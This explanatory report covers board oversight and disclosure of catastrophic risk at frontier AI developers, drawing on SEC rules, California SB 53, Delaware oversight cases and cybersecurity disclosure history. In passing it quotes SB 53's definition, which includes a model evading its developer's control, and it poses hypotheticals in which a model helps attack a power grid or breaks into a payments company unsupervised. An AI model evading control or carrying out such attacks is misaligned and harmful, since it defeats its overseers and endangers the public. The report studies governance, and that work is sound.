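# Disclosure of board oversight of catastrophic risk at frontier AI developers

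## What boards do about risk and how companies report it

Board oversight of catastrophic risk is the directors' supervision of how a company's management identifies, assesses and limits the risk of mass death or very large-scale damage. It matters especially at frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, because some of them say these models could cause such harm. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, filed a prospectus in October 2026 that warned prospective shareholders of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Hindustan Times, *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*, 2026). Most of what outsiders know about a board's oversight comes from documents the company publishes, only some of which are legally required.

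### Boards, management and committees

Shareholders usually elect a company's board of directors, which appoints the chief executive and can dismiss them. At Anthropic, though, an independent trust elects four of the seven directors, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Management, meaning the chief executive and the other executives, runs the company from day to day. At an AI developer, management decides what to train, which tests to run on a model and, usually, when to release it.

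The Lipton Archive's *Risk management and the board of directors* (2021) says that a board "cannot and should not be involved in day-to-day risk management", but should actively monitor the main risks, use committees where they help and record this work in its minutes. Courts in Delaware, where many large US companies incorporate, treat this oversight as a duty. Nixon Peabody's *The role and construction of risk committees* (2010) explains that directors there must try in good faith to oversee the reporting systems that bring risks to light. It is therefore reasonable to ask who reads the raw test results of a new model, what part of them reaches the board, and when, but not to expect directors to have studied the results.

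A committee is a group of directors to whom the full board assigns a subject, such as the accounts or executive pay. Some boards also have a risk or safety committee. A written charter normally sets out the committee's subject, members and powers. Regulation S-K is the main list of non-financial disclosures that the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) requires of public companies. According to the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations, Item 407 of Regulation S-K requires a company to make the charters of its audit, pay and nominating committees available, either on its website or periodically in an appendix to a shareholder document. The requirement does not cover safety committees, so a listed company can assign catastrophic risk to a committee without making that committee's charter public.

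### Four decision rights

A company that says its board "oversees" safety says very little about what power the board has. A board or committee may have the right to be notified of a decision, to be consulted before it is made, to approve it, or to block it.

Halden, an imaginary developer, has finished a model, and its chief executive wants to release it on June 15. Tests on June 1 show that the model gives real help to someone trying to break into a power grid's control systems. Filters stop most such requests. The head of safety thinks another month of work would stop nearly all of them. Halden's board has a safety committee of four directors.

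- **Notified.** The chief executive decides on June 10 and sends the committee the test results and the decision on June 12. The directors can ask questions. The release goes ahead whatever they think of the answers.
- **Consulted.** The results arrive on June 5, while the matter is still open, and three of the four directors advise waiting for better filters. The chief executive hears them out and releases the model on June 15 anyway. Their advice is in the minutes, which makes it awkward to ignore, but it binds nobody.
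- **Approves.** Halden cannot release the model until a majority of the committee votes yes. On June 14 the committee meets, runs out of time and adjourns. There is no release on June 15.
- **Can block.** The chief executive's decision takes effect unless a majority votes to stop it. The same adjournment on June 14 now lets the release go ahead.

Approval and blocking powers look alike on paper, but when directors are slow, divided or badly informed, a release that needs their approval waits, while one they can only block goes ahead. A right to block also depends heavily on timing, because a committee that receives the test results the evening before release has little more than a right to be notified.

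Company policies can give a board the right to receive some risk reports and the right to approve others. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's framework for managing catastrophic risk, the chief executive and a designated officer approve a risk report and then share it with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The board and the trust must approve the report only if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the risks that other developers' models already pose.

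A full board that only receives notice can still order the chief executive to stop, or replace the chief executive, because it has final authority over the company's affairs. A committee has only the powers that the board has delegated to it, and an outside trust has only those in its founding documents. The four rights describe what happens when nobody wants a confrontation, which is probably the case for most releases.

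### Materiality and the channels of disclosure

Materiality is the key test in US securities law. A fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably think it important in deciding whether to buy, sell or vote. To decide whether an uncertain event is material, courts weigh both its probability and its magnitude.

The materiality test suits catastrophic risk poorly, because a shareholder can lose no more than the price of the shares, while most of the damage in a catastrophe would fall on people who own none. A one-in-a-thousand chance of disaster may matter little to a fund with holdings in five hundred companies but a great deal to the city where the disaster would happen. The SEC's present chairman, Paul Atkins, wants to rely on the test even more. He favours materiality "as the only standard" for disclosure, meaning usefulness for investors' financial decisions, according to A&O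 Shearman's *The SEC's Public Company Agenda* (2026). In Mayer Brown's *SEC Proposes New Executive Comp Disclosure Rules* (2026), he appeals to the needs of "the reasonable investor" rather than the particular preferences of one investor. Even under this test, however, a developer that devotes pages of its prospectus to catastrophe has already treated the danger as something investors need to know about, and it would struggle to argue that they have no interest in how the danger is overseen.

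Six kinds of document can contain information about board oversight. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, governs the last three in the table, though other jurisdictions have their own rules.

| Channel | Who must use it | Who reads it | Liability for a false statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy statement | US listed companies, before a shareholder vote | Shareholders, voting advisers, SEC staff | Suits by shareholders or the SEC under Rule 14a-9, if the falsehood is material |
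| Annual report (Form 10-K) | Companies registered with the SEC | Investors, analysts, SEC staff | Section 18 of the Exchange Act, for investors who relied on it; Rule 10b-5, for fraud |
| Registration statement (S-1) | Companies about to sell shares to the US public | Prospective buyers | Section 11 of the Securities Act; buyers need not prove intent |
| Safety framework | Large frontier developers | Researchers, officials, customers, the press | Civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation |
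| System card or risk report | Frontier developers, with each new model; SB 53 does not require a periodic risk report | The same | The same, for large developers |
| Confidential filing | Large frontier developers, to California's Office of Emergency Services | A small number of officials | The same |

The proxy statement is the disclosure that deals most directly with boards. Item 407(h) requires a company to disclose in it "the extent of the board's role in the risk oversight" of the business. The SEC left the form of this disclosure open when it adopted the wording in 2009. According to the passage quoted in Orrick's *Comment Letter Trend* (2023), a company may describe oversight by the whole board, a risk committee or the audit committee, and may want to explain how information reaches them from the people who manage risk daily. Many companies gave little detail. *Staff Comments* (2023),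 a note for securities lawyers, reports that SEC staff sent about three dozen letters in 2022 asking companies for more, including whether and why the board itself oversaw certain material risks. Even so, a company can comply with the text of Item 407(h) without mentioning catastrophic risk, naming any decision right the board holds or saying whether the board has ever used one.

"Annual report" can mean either the Form 10-K, which a company files with the SEC, or a report to shareholders that goes out with the proxy statement. Many companies use the 10-K for both. Companies "furnish" the shareholder report rather than "file" it, as Mondaq's *SEC Proposes To Streamline Proxy Solicitation Requirements* notes in describing a September 2026 plan to end the duty to deliver it. Section 18 covers only filed documents, so the same sentence about a board can carry more legal weight in the 10-K than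 in the shareholder report.

Liability is heaviest for the S-1. If it contains a material falsehood, people who bought the shares can sue the company without showing that anyone meant to deceive them. They can also sue the directors, who are liable unless they prove that they took reasonable care. Lawyers respond by warning of a wide range of risks, and Anthropic's risk factors ran to over 90 pages. The threat of lawsuits probably also discourages detail about governance. Few buyers can complain that a company exaggerated its dangers, but they could complain about a statement such as "the committee reviews every release" if the committee had missed one.

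The AI documents carry lighter penalties. *California SB 53* (2025), in AGORA's copy, defines large frontier developers as those with annual revenue above $500 million and a model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. They must publish a safety framework and, with each new model, summaries of their risk assessments. They can include the summaries in a system card, the document in which a developer reports a model's tests and limits. No frontier developer may make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, unless it spoke in good faith and the statement was reasonable at the time. The penalty clause, in Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*, covers only large developers, and only the state's Attorney General can sue to enforce it. The Tech Portal puts Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 at $16.96 billion, so the maximum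 fine for one violation equals about eight minutes of its revenue. A listed developer faces a greater threat from investors, who can sue for fraud if statements on its website misled them on a material point.

Confidential filing exists because some safety information is dangerous or commercially valuable. In *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) proposed that developers give details of training runs only to governments, and share information on risks and safeguards with governments, other developers and independent experts. The information shared more widely would include internal governance, such as cases where review procedures failed or a company never adopted them. Under California's more restrictive system, large developers send the Office of Emergency Services summaries of the catastrophic risks from internal use of their models.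 They do this every three months unless they set another reasonable schedule, and the reports are exempt from the state's public records law. Outsiders cannot compare these reports with what the companies' directors received.

### Listed and private companies

The first three channels belong to securities law, and a private company can avoid them for years. A company must file annual reports once it sells shares to the public, lists on an exchange, or has more than $10 million in assets and a class of shares with either 2,000 holders of record or 500 who do not qualify as wealthy or professional investors. Shares that employees receive as pay generally do not count toward these thresholds. Venture funds and corporate backers negotiate contracts that give them information the public never sees. Two obligations still apply to a private developer: the federal ban on securities fraud, which covers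 private share sales, and SB 53.

The public record on AI boards is uneven because some developers have long been public companies, while others listed only recently or remain private. Alphabet, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta have published proxy statements for years. Anthropic was private until its shares began trading on November 19, 2026 (WGCU, *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO*, 2026). SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, had listed in June. OpenAI submitted a confidential filing that month (Los Angeles Times, *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing*, 2026) but does not plan to list before 2027 (Hürriyet Daily News, *Anthropic began trading after biggest IPO*, 2026).

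A company preparing to go public can keep its draft filing confidential for months. Anthropic filed confidentially in June, and the draft was still unpublished when the Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk* described its leaked contents in late September.

The SEC may also loosen the rules for listed companies. Its staff are reviewing Regulation S-K line by line, and the Commission has proposed at least five years of lighter requirements for every newly public company, according to A&O Shearman. The relief the firm lists concerns executive pay and audits of internal controls. The SEC's *Executive Compensation Disclosure Reform* (2026) would not amend Item 407 either, so for now listed companies must still describe the board's role in risk oversight.

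### Two definitions of catastrophic risk

The risks a board hears about also depend on what the company counts as catastrophic. California's SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or evading the control of its developer or user. The definition excludes lawful activity of the federal government. A California State Assembly committee analysis shows that an earlier draft set the threshold at more than 100 people, so the final figure is partly a result of negotiation.

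By contrast, Anthropic expressly declines to adopt any statutory definition of catastrophic risk. In a footnote to its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the company uses the term "in its plain meaning" for the most severe potential harms, such as existential threats or the "fundamental destabilization of global systems".

Officials can hold a company to a numerical threshold for catastrophic risk and apply the same threshold to its competitors, but it leaves out slow or diffuse harms. The plain meaning of the term covers the outcomes that people fear most, but the company must judge which outcomes qualify.

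In another example involving Halden, the safety team has two findings for its quarterly memo to the board. The first is that the new model has automated much of the company's research and so doubled the pace of progress in AI, which could upset the balance of power between states. The second is that the model, acting unsupervised, could break into a payments company and destroy property worth $1.2 billion.

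If Halden's procedures limit board reports to findings that meet the SB 53 definition, the memo includes the cyberattack but omits the research finding, because faster research is not a single incident with measurable deaths or damage. If the procedures use the plain meaning of "catastrophic risk" instead, the memo includes the research finding. Anthropic lists automated research among the capabilities that call for stronger protections. The cyberattack threatens neither human survival nor the global order, so management could reasonably keep it off the board's agenda. A developer that wants its board to see both findings has to write both tests into its procedures. Anthropic handles statutory tests in separate compliance frameworks.

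## How boards came to answer for major risks, 1996 to 2021

Directors of American companies once had little legal reason to ask how management handled serious risks, and even less to disclose it. That began to change in 1996, when a Delaware judge wrote that directors must try to make sure bad news reaches them. After the 2008 financial crisis, federal regulators told listed companies to describe how their boards oversee risk, and told large banks to assign that oversight to a dedicated board committee.

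### The Caremark duty

The Delaware cases are derivative suits, in which a shareholder sues the directors on the company's behalf and any money recovered goes to the company. Before suing, the shareholder must normally ask the board to bring the suit. A court excuses this step if most of the directors could not consider the request impartially, for example because they face a substantial likelihood of liability. Directors therefore ask the court to dismiss the suit at the outset, and many oversight cases end at that stage.

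Caremark International was a health care company with about 7,000 employees. It paid doctors for consulting, research and patient monitoring, and some of them also referred patients to it. Federal law forbids payment for referring patients whose care the government funds. In 1994 a grand jury charged that the company and its predecessor had paid one Minneapolis doctor more than $1.1 million to distribute a growth hormone. Caremark pleaded guilty to mail fraud and paid a total of about $250 million to public and private parties.

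Caremark's shareholders sued its directors for failing to supervise the staff. Delaware's Supreme Court had held in 1963 that directors with no cause for suspicion need not run a "corporate system of espionage", which was an obstacle to their claim. In *In re Caremark International Inc. Derivative Litigation*, Chancellor William Allen (1996) read that precedent narrowly. He reasoned that a board cannot supervise what it never hears about, and that federal sentencing guidelines now rewarded companies with compliance programmes. He concluded that directors must try in good faith to ensure that the company has an adequate system for bringing information to them.

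Allen made the duty hard to enforce, because only "a sustained or systematic failure" of oversight would show the bad faith needed for liability. He argued that a less demanding standard would discourage qualified people from serving on boards.

Caremark's directors were far from liable. Their ethics committee had received an outside auditor's report that found no material weaknesses in the company's controls, and the company had issued an ethics manual and opened a hotline for reporting misconduct. Allen called the claims extremely weak and approved a settlement that paid the company nothing. The settlement created a compliance committee of four directors, two of them from outside management, that would meet at least four times a year.

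Delaware's Supreme Court adopted the duty ten years later in *Stone v. Ritter*. Two customers of AmSouth, a bank, had run a Ponzi scheme through their accounts, according to Quimbee's *Stone v. Ritter*. The bank had failed to report suspicious transactions and paid $50 million in fines and penalties. Its board had nevertheless set up a compliance system. *The AmSouth Litigation* (2020), a summary by Richards, Layton & Finger, which defended the directors, lists an officer responsible for money-laundering rules, a compliance department of nineteen, a committee on suspicious activity and quarterly oversight by the board's audit committee. Although the system had failed, the board did have one, and the court affirmed the dismissal of the suit.

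The ruling gave the duty its present form. Directors are liable if they utterly fail to set up any reporting system, or if they set one up and then consciously fail to monitor it. According to Compliance Week, a shareholder who sues must show in either case that the directors knew they were not meeting their obligations.

The court also classed such a failure as a breach of the duty of loyalty rather than the duty of care. Delaware allows a company's charter to free directors from damages for carelessness but not for disloyalty, so a charter clause of that kind, which Caremark had, does not protect a director who ignored the oversight duty in bad faith.

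### Blue Bell

For years after *Stone*, courts dismissed Caremark claims even where the harm was severe. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), Chief Justice Leo Strine cites a suit against the directors of General Motors that failed although customers had died. It failed because the company had a system for reporting risk to the board, and the plaintiffs argued that it should have had a better one.

*Marchand* had the opposite outcome. It concerned Blue Bell, a Texas company that makes ice cream and little else. Listeria, a potentially deadly bacterium, spread through its plants. Eight people had fallen ill by the time the company recalled all its products in April 2015, and three of them died. Blue Bell laid off more than a third of its workforce, ran short of cash and had to accept an investment that diluted its shareholders.

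The complaint compared what management knew about listeria with what the board was told. Blue Bell had five positive listeria tests in 2013 and ten in 2014. Two positive results from an outside laboratory arrived in January 2014 but do not appear in the minutes of the January 29 board meeting. In September, a vice president told the directors that a sanitation audit had gone well. That was the only recorded discussion of food safety before the recalls. The board did not discuss listeria when it met on February 19, 2015, days after Texas officials had reported it in the company's products. The first recall came four days after that meeting.

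Blue Bell's board had no committee for food safety, no regular time to discuss it and no rule requiring management to pass on safety reports. The directors answered that the company had safety manuals, commissioned audits and underwent government inspections, and that management regularly briefed them on operations. The lower court had accepted this as a monitoring system, but Strine disagreed. He wrote that following a regulator's rules showed only what management was doing, and that the Caremark duty would be a "chimera" if a general discussion of operations were enough. Food safety was "mission critical" for a company with one product, so the board had to make some effort to hear about it.

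The ruling let the case go forward without deciding whether the directors had broken the law, because a court at that stage takes the plaintiff's well-supported allegations as true. The parties settled for $60 million in 2020.

Strine also wrote that such claims usually fail when the board has a relevant committee, has a protocol for receiving regular reports, or uses outside monitors. A board that takes most of these steps cannot leave the subject off its agenda for years, but it may not become much better at judging risk.

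### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. In both cases flight-control software acted on a faulty sensor reading and repeatedly pushed the nose down. Shareholders sued, and in September 2021 Vice Chancellor Morgan Zurn of Delaware's Court of Chancery refused to dismiss their claims against the directors.

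Zurn followed *Marchand* closely. No committee of Boeing's board had specific responsibility for airplane safety. The audit committee handled risk in general but did not regularly discuss safety, and management had no protocol for bringing safety problems to the board. After the first crash, the directors waited more than three weeks to hold a conference call about it, and attendance was optional. Zurn treated that crash as a warning the directors had ignored, so the claim met both parts of the *Stone* test. Fortune (2021) reported that she dismissed the claims against individual executives because the failure to set up a board-level system was the board's own.

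The directors' public statements also counted against them. After the second crash, Boeing's lead director gave interviews about how promptly the board had responded to the first. Zurn concluded from the company's records that his account was false, and she took such claims as a sign that the directors knew what they should have been doing. An untrue description of oversight can therefore mislead investors and also help to prove bad faith.

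The case settled for $237.5 million, according to JD Supra. The directors' insurers paid the money to Boeing. Zurn acknowledged that the passengers and their families were the main victims, but the suit was about what she called "another set of victims: Boeing as an enterprise, and its stockholders".

The Caremark duty protects a company and its shareholders, which seriously limits what it can do about catastrophic risk. If an AI developer's model caused a disaster, shareholders could sue over the company's losses, but people outside the company would need to rely on some other law. Delaware's courts have also been readier to apply the duty to breaches of law than to bad business bets. In 2009 the Court of Chancery dismissed a suit over Citigroup's losses on subprime mortgages, partly because it did not want to second-guess the directors' judgment of business risk. California's SB 53 narrows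 this gap for frontier developers, since ignoring the statute's requirements is a legal compliance problem as well as a safety problem. The duty also binds only directors of Delaware corporations. Microsoft is incorporated in Washington State, and SpaceX moved its incorporation to Texas in 2024.

### Proving what a board did not do

Shareholders use Section 220 of Delaware's corporation law to find out what a board discussed. It lets them inspect a company's books and records for a proper purpose. Investigating possible wrongdoing qualifies if they can show a credible basis for suspicion. The Delaware Court of Chancery noted in a case about Disney that judges had repeatedly urged shareholders to inspect records before suing.

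A lawyer who has the board's minutes can list the dates on which management learned of a problem and check whether the board's records mention it. If they never do, the court may infer that nobody told the directors. The directors may have discussed the problem without the minutes recording it, but a judge deciding whether to dismiss a case must draw reasonable inferences in the shareholder's favour. Boeing gave its shareholders hundreds of thousands of pages, which made the absence of safety discussions stronger evidence that the board had not held any.

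Board records can also help defeat a shareholder suit. A letter from Chancellor William Chandler shows that the shareholders in *Stone* had obtained minutes of AmSouth's board and audit committee, along with a consultant's report on the bank's controls against money laundering. The Supreme Court relied largely on that report when it ruled for the directors. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Weil Gotshal Discusses Boeing Decision and Board Oversight of Product Safety Risks* (2021) advises boards to document their oversight in a form they can give to shareholders who ask for it.

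Delaware narrowed shareholders' right to inspect company records in March 2025. Courts had sometimes ordered companies to hand over emails when the formal record was incomplete. The amended law limits most requests to listed documents, including board and committee minutes, materials directors received in connection with actions they took, and questionnaires on directors' and officers' independence. The shareholder must describe the purpose and the records with reasonable particularity. To get other records, a shareholder must generally show a compelling need and prove by clear and convincing evidence that the specific records are essential. If a company has no minutes, the court can order it to produce an equivalent.

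Suppose the safety committee of Halden, the imaginary developer, sees forty slides of test results in May, asks questions and takes no vote. The minutes read "management updated the committee on model safety". A shareholder can still get the minutes. On a strict reading of the amended law, the slides are harder to get because the committee took no action in connection with them, and the head of safety's worried email to the chief executive is harder still. Much of a board's oversight consists of briefings like this one, so the amendments make it harder for shareholders to show that a board discussed a subject badly. Shareholders can still show that a board never discussed a subject, as in *Marchand*.

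### A duty to describe and a duty to build

The financial crisis drew federal attention to directors' understanding of risk. On December 16, 2009, the SEC voted 4 to 1 to make companies disclose more to shareholders before they vote, and the rules took effect on February 28, 2010, according to Gibson Dunn (2009). The adopting release, the SEC's *Proxy Disclosure Enhancements*, added Item 407(h) to Regulation S-K. Under this item, companies must disclose the extent of the board's role in risk oversight, such as "how the board administers its oversight function". They must also disclose how that role affects the board's leadership structure, such as whether one person serves as both chair and chief executive.

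The SEC softened the package before adopting it. NC State notes that the draft would have required companies to describe the board's role in the risk management process, while the final version requires them to describe its role in risk oversight. The SEC also deleted a reference to directors' "risk assessment skills" from a companion rule on their qualifications, so a company does not have to disclose whether anyone on its board is competent to judge its main risk.

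The Federal Reserve went further with banks. In 2014 it adopted a rule under the Dodd-Frank Act, the main US reform law after the crisis, that requires large bank holding companies to keep a risk committee of the board. Since a 2019 revision, the rule has applied this requirement to companies with at least $50 billion in assets. The committee must have a written charter, an independent chair and at least one member who has managed risk at a large, complex firm. It must meet at least quarterly and keep full records. At companies with at least $100 billion in assets, it must also be a separate committee with no other function, and the chief risk officer must report to it every quarter.

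If Halden were listed, it could write under Item 407(h) that "the full board oversees material risks with the help of the audit committee". That statement, if true, would probably comply even if the audit committee had never seen a safety test. Under a rule like the Federal Reserve's, Halden would have to create a committee, find a director who understood the subject and have the head of safety report to the committee four times a year. The Federal Reserve's examiners could then ask for the records, which readers of a proxy statement cannot do.

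The bank rule also requires the committee to approve the bank's risk management policies, though not each loan or trade. At an AI developer, the equivalent committee would approve the safety framework and leave individual releases to management.

### Whether describing oversight changes it

A duty to describe board oversight might still improve it. Companies have to draft the description each year, and a lawyer who asks which committee handles product safety may find that none does. Shareholders can also compare companies and press the weaker ones to improve.

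The evidence for this effect is weak. Item 407(h) took effect for nearly all US listed companies in the same proxy season, just after the financial crisis had already made boards pay more attention to risk. Researchers therefore have no obvious comparison group, and an increase in risk committees after 2010 would not show that the rule caused the increase. Measuring how much companies wrote about risk oversight is easier, but a longer disclosure may reflect only better drafting.

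The SEC staff's 2022 letters suggest that many descriptions of board oversight were still general twelve years after the rule took effect. *SEC focuses on Item 407 board governance disclosure* (Shannon, 2023) describes reviews of the most basic points, including how the board carries out its oversight.

Boeing's case is a reason to expect less from disclosure. The company was subject to Item 407(h) for nearly nine years before the first crash. Its proxy statements described risk oversight by the board and its committees but did not disclose that no committee was responsible for airplane safety. Blue Bell's case is not evidence either way, because the company was private and outside the proxy rules.

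Rules about structure have somewhat better support. In *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (2013), Andrew Ellul and Vijay Yerramilli scored about seventy US bank holding companies on the strength and independence of their risk functions, using measures such as the risk officer's rank and the board committee's experience. Banks with higher scores before the financial crisis had fewer bad loans and a lower risk of extreme losses during it. This is a correlation, and cautious banks may have chosen both stronger controls and safer loans.

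A required risk committee did not ensure effective oversight at Silicon Valley Bank, which failed in March 2023 after rising interest rates cut the value of its bonds and depositors fled. The committee met 18 times in 2022, according to the bank's last proxy statement, but the bank had no chief risk officer for about eight months of that year. The Federal Reserve's review, published in April 2023, found that management had not given the board adequate information about the bank's risks and that the board had not held management to account. The number of meetings is the figure companies most readily disclose, but it does not indicate what directors learned in them.

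### Boeing's board after the crashes

Boeing changed its board before the Delaware court ruled. In April 2019, a month after the second crash, it set up a temporary committee of directors to review how the company designed and built aircraft. Later that year it created a permanent Aerospace Safety Committee, first chaired by Edmund Giambastiani, a retired admiral. It also formed an internal safety organisation that reported to the committee, and made safety experience a criterion for choosing directors. In October 2019 the board took the chairmanship away from the chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, and in December it dismissed him.

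In the 2021 settlement, Boeing also agreed to appoint another director with experience in aviation, engineering or product safety, and to keep at least three such directors on the board. It agreed to keep the roles of chair and chief executive separate, to appoint an ombudsperson to whom employees could take concerns, and to report publicly each year on its safety measures.

Shareholders could now learn from Boeing's proxy statements who sat on the safety committee, what it was responsible for and how many times it met. From 2022, Boeing's chief safety officer also published an annual report. Boeing described the committee's purpose as overseeing and ensuring the safe design, production and operation of its products. These disclosures did not show whether the committee had ever delayed a delivery or whether management needed its consent for anything.

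In January 2024 a panel blew out of a nearly new Boeing 737 MAX over Oregon because workers had not reinstalled the bolts that held it in place. Nobody died. The next month an expert review that Congress had ordered after the 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019 reported a "disconnect" between Boeing's senior management and the rest of the company on safety culture. Boeing's board had created its safety committee more than four years earlier.

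## Cybersecurity disclosure moves from guidance to rule, 2011 to 2026

Item 407(h) contains only a general requirement for listed companies to disclose risk oversight. For cybersecurity, the SEC relied on guidance for twelve years before writing a separate, more specific requirement, which banking groups have since asked it to repeal.

### Guidance, 2011 to 2022

Guidance explains how a regulator interprets its existing rules and creates no new duty. The staff of the SEC's Division of Corporation Finance, who review companies' filings, issued guidance on cybersecurity in 2011. According to the release adopting the SEC's later rule (SEC, 2023), the staff acknowledged that no disclosure requirement mentioned cybersecurity. They identified several requirements that could still apply, including those on risk factors, legal proceedings and management's discussion of financial results, but none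 that concerned the board.

In February 2018 the Commission issued its own guidance, which also covered Item 407. It said that if cyber risk was material to a company's business, the company should describe the board's role in overseeing that risk as part of its disclosure on risk oversight. A company that judged the risk immaterial could still omit this description.

The staff continued to find gaps. Companies gave very different amounts of detail about incidents and mixed cyber risks with unrelated ones. Some incidents that the press had reported did not appear in company filings. One opponent of a rule argued that disclosures should vary because each company has to judge its own circumstances. Another had surveyed its members, and 64.3% of the 192 respondents said their investors had not engaged with them on the subject. The SEC agreed that disclosure had improved since 2018 but said guidance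 could not make it consistent or comparable.

The Commission proposed a rule in March 2022 and received more than 150 comment letters. It adopted a narrower version on July 26, 2023, by 3 votes to 2, according to Gibson Dunn's *SEC Adopts New Rules on Cybersecurity Disclosure for Public Companies* (2023). Companies had to describe their governance of cyber risk in annual reports for fiscal years ending on or after December 15, 2023. For most, the first such report was the Form 10-K they filed in early 2024.

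### The elements of Item 106

The rule added Item 106 to Regulation S-K. Paragraph (b) covers a company's processes for assessing and managing cyber risk, and paragraph (c) covers governance. The SEC shortened paragraph (c) considerably between the proposal and the final rule.

| Element of Item 106(c) | What the company must describe | What the SEC dropped from the 2022 proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Board oversight | The board's oversight of risks from cybersecurity threats | Whether and how the board considers these risks in its work on strategy, risk management and finance |
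| Responsible committee | Any committee or subcommittee responsible for that oversight | Any individual directors responsible |
| Information to the board | The processes that inform the board or committee about the risks | How often the board or committee discusses them |
| Management's role | Which managers or management committees assess and handle material cyber risks, their expertise, how they learn of and monitor incidents, and whether they report to the board | How often they report to the board, and whether the company has a chief information security officer |

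The word "material" limits the last element but not the first three. The Commission reasoned that if directors choose to oversee a risk, investors will want to know, whereas managers deal with many risks too small to matter to investors. The same reasoning would apply to a safety committee at an AI developer, since a board that creates one has chosen to oversee the risk.

Item 106(c) does not require companies to disclose what their directors can decide. A company whose committee hears one presentation a year could comply with much the same wording as a company whose committee must approve the security plan. The rule also does not require any company to have a committee, or even a security programme. One commenter accused the SEC of trying to take over the job of keeping the country safe from cyberattacks. The SEC answered that its rules were "indifferent as to whether and to what degree"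 a company had chosen to manage the risk. Item 106 therefore requires companies only to describe their arrangements, as Item 407(h) does, but it is more specific about what they must describe.

The SEC's Investor Advisory Committee had suggested extending Item 106 to registration statements, but the final rule did not do so. A company going public therefore first has to make these disclosures in the annual report that follows its listing, which is too late for investors deciding whether to buy shares in the offering.

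### Why the SEC dropped directors' expertise

The 2022 proposal also included Item 407(j), which would have required companies to disclose any cybersecurity expertise among their directors, such as past jobs or certifications. Supporters told the SEC that investors needed this information to vote on directors and to judge how well a company could handle cybersecurity risk.

Many commenters objected to the proposal, arguing that boards face a changing range of risks and need broad judgment more than a specialist in one of them. They also predicted that the rule would push companies to recruit cyber experts, who were in short supply, and that some companies would pay for a new director with money better spent on defences. Others worried that hackers or foreign governments would target any director named as a company's expert. Even opponents largely supported the part of the proposal that protected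 these directors from extra legal liability.

The SEC dropped its plan to make companies disclose their directors' cybersecurity expertise, though companies must now describe the expertise of the managers who handle cyber risk. It accepted that managers design and run most security processes, and that directors with general experience of risk often oversee those processes well, "as they do with other sophisticated technical matters". It added that a company that considered an expert director necessary would probably mention this under Item 106 anyway. The Commission had made a similar choice about directors' risk skills in 2009.

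The SEC's argument holds where directors can understand a problem once someone shows it to them. Blue Bell's directors did not need a microbiologist to understand a positive listeria test. The argument is weaker where the evidence is hard to interpret, as test results on a frontier AI model probably are, because a director without technical knowledge may not notice what a briefing leaves out.

### Incident reports on Form 8-K

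The 2023 rule also requires companies to report material cyber incidents on Form 8-K, which they use to tell investors about important events between periodic reports. Under the new Item 1.05, a company has four business days after determining that an incident is material to report its nature, scope, timing and likely impact (Morrison Foerster, *SEC Adopts Cybersecurity Disclosure Rules for Public Companies*). If some of this information is still unknown, the company must add it later by amending the report.

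The deadline runs from when the company decides the incident is material, not from when it discovers the incident. Suppose Halden, the imaginary developer, were listed. If it found an intruder in its systems on a Monday and concluded on the Friday of the following week that the breach was material, its report would be due the Thursday after that. The rule requires companies to make this decision without unreasonable delay.

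Commenters warned that early disclosure could alert the attackers, attract new ones and give them a "road map". The SEC responded by reducing what companies must report. According to JD Supra, the final rule does not require them to disclose whether the incident is continuing, whether they have repaired the damage or whether data were compromised. A company may also delay its report if the US Attorney General determines that disclosure would pose a substantial risk to national security or public safety. The initial delay lasts up to 30 days. The Attorney General can extend it by 30 more and, in extraordinary circumstances, by a further 60.

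In November 2023, a ransomware gang called AlphV complained to the SEC that the software company MeridianLink had not reported the gang's attack on it, although companies did not have to start reporting incidents under the rule until December 18. Some companies reported too much, filing under Item 1.05 before they had found an incident material. In May 2024, Erik Gerding, the head of the Division of Corporation Finance, asked them to use a different item of the form so that investors would not mistake small incidents for serious ones.

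Item 1.05 covers only part of what could go wrong at an AI developer. A cybersecurity incident is an unauthorized occurrence that jeopardizes the information systems a company owns or uses, including outside cloud services, or the information on them. Accidents count, so a developer that exposed customer data by mistake would have to consider whether to report it. The theft of a model would also count as an incident. But if a customer used Halden's model to attack a power grid, the systems Halden uses and the data on them would be intact, so Item 1.05 would not apply, no matter how many people lost power. Halden's shareholders might still learn of the attack through other disclosure rules, but not on Item 1.05's timetable.

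### What the largest companies disclosed

*Cybersecurity disclosures*, by the accounting and consulting firm EY, tracks what the Fortune 100 (the hundred largest US companies by revenue) have told investors since 2018, both before and after the rule. The 2024 figures cover the 79 companies that had filed both a proxy statement and a 10-K by May 31 of that year.

| Share of companies disclosing | 2018 | 2020 | 2022 | 2024 | Does Item 106 ask for it? |
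|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least one board committee oversees cybersecurity | 76% | 85% | 89% | 95% | Yes |
| How management reports to the board or committee | 51% | 57% | 78% | 96% | Yes |
| The chief information security officer informs the board | 9% | 16% | 28% | 70% | Yes, if that officer is responsible for the risk |
| Use of an outside independent adviser | 15% | 16% | 34% | 87% | Yes |
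| Management reports at least annually or quarterly | 13% | 18% | 44% | 57% | No (proposed, then dropped) |
| Cyber expertise on the board, or sought for it | 42% | 61% | 68% | 85% | No (proposed, then dropped) |
| Simulations or other response exercises | 3% | 6% | 9% | 47% | No |
| Alignment with an outside security framework | 2% | 4% | 20% | 57% | No |

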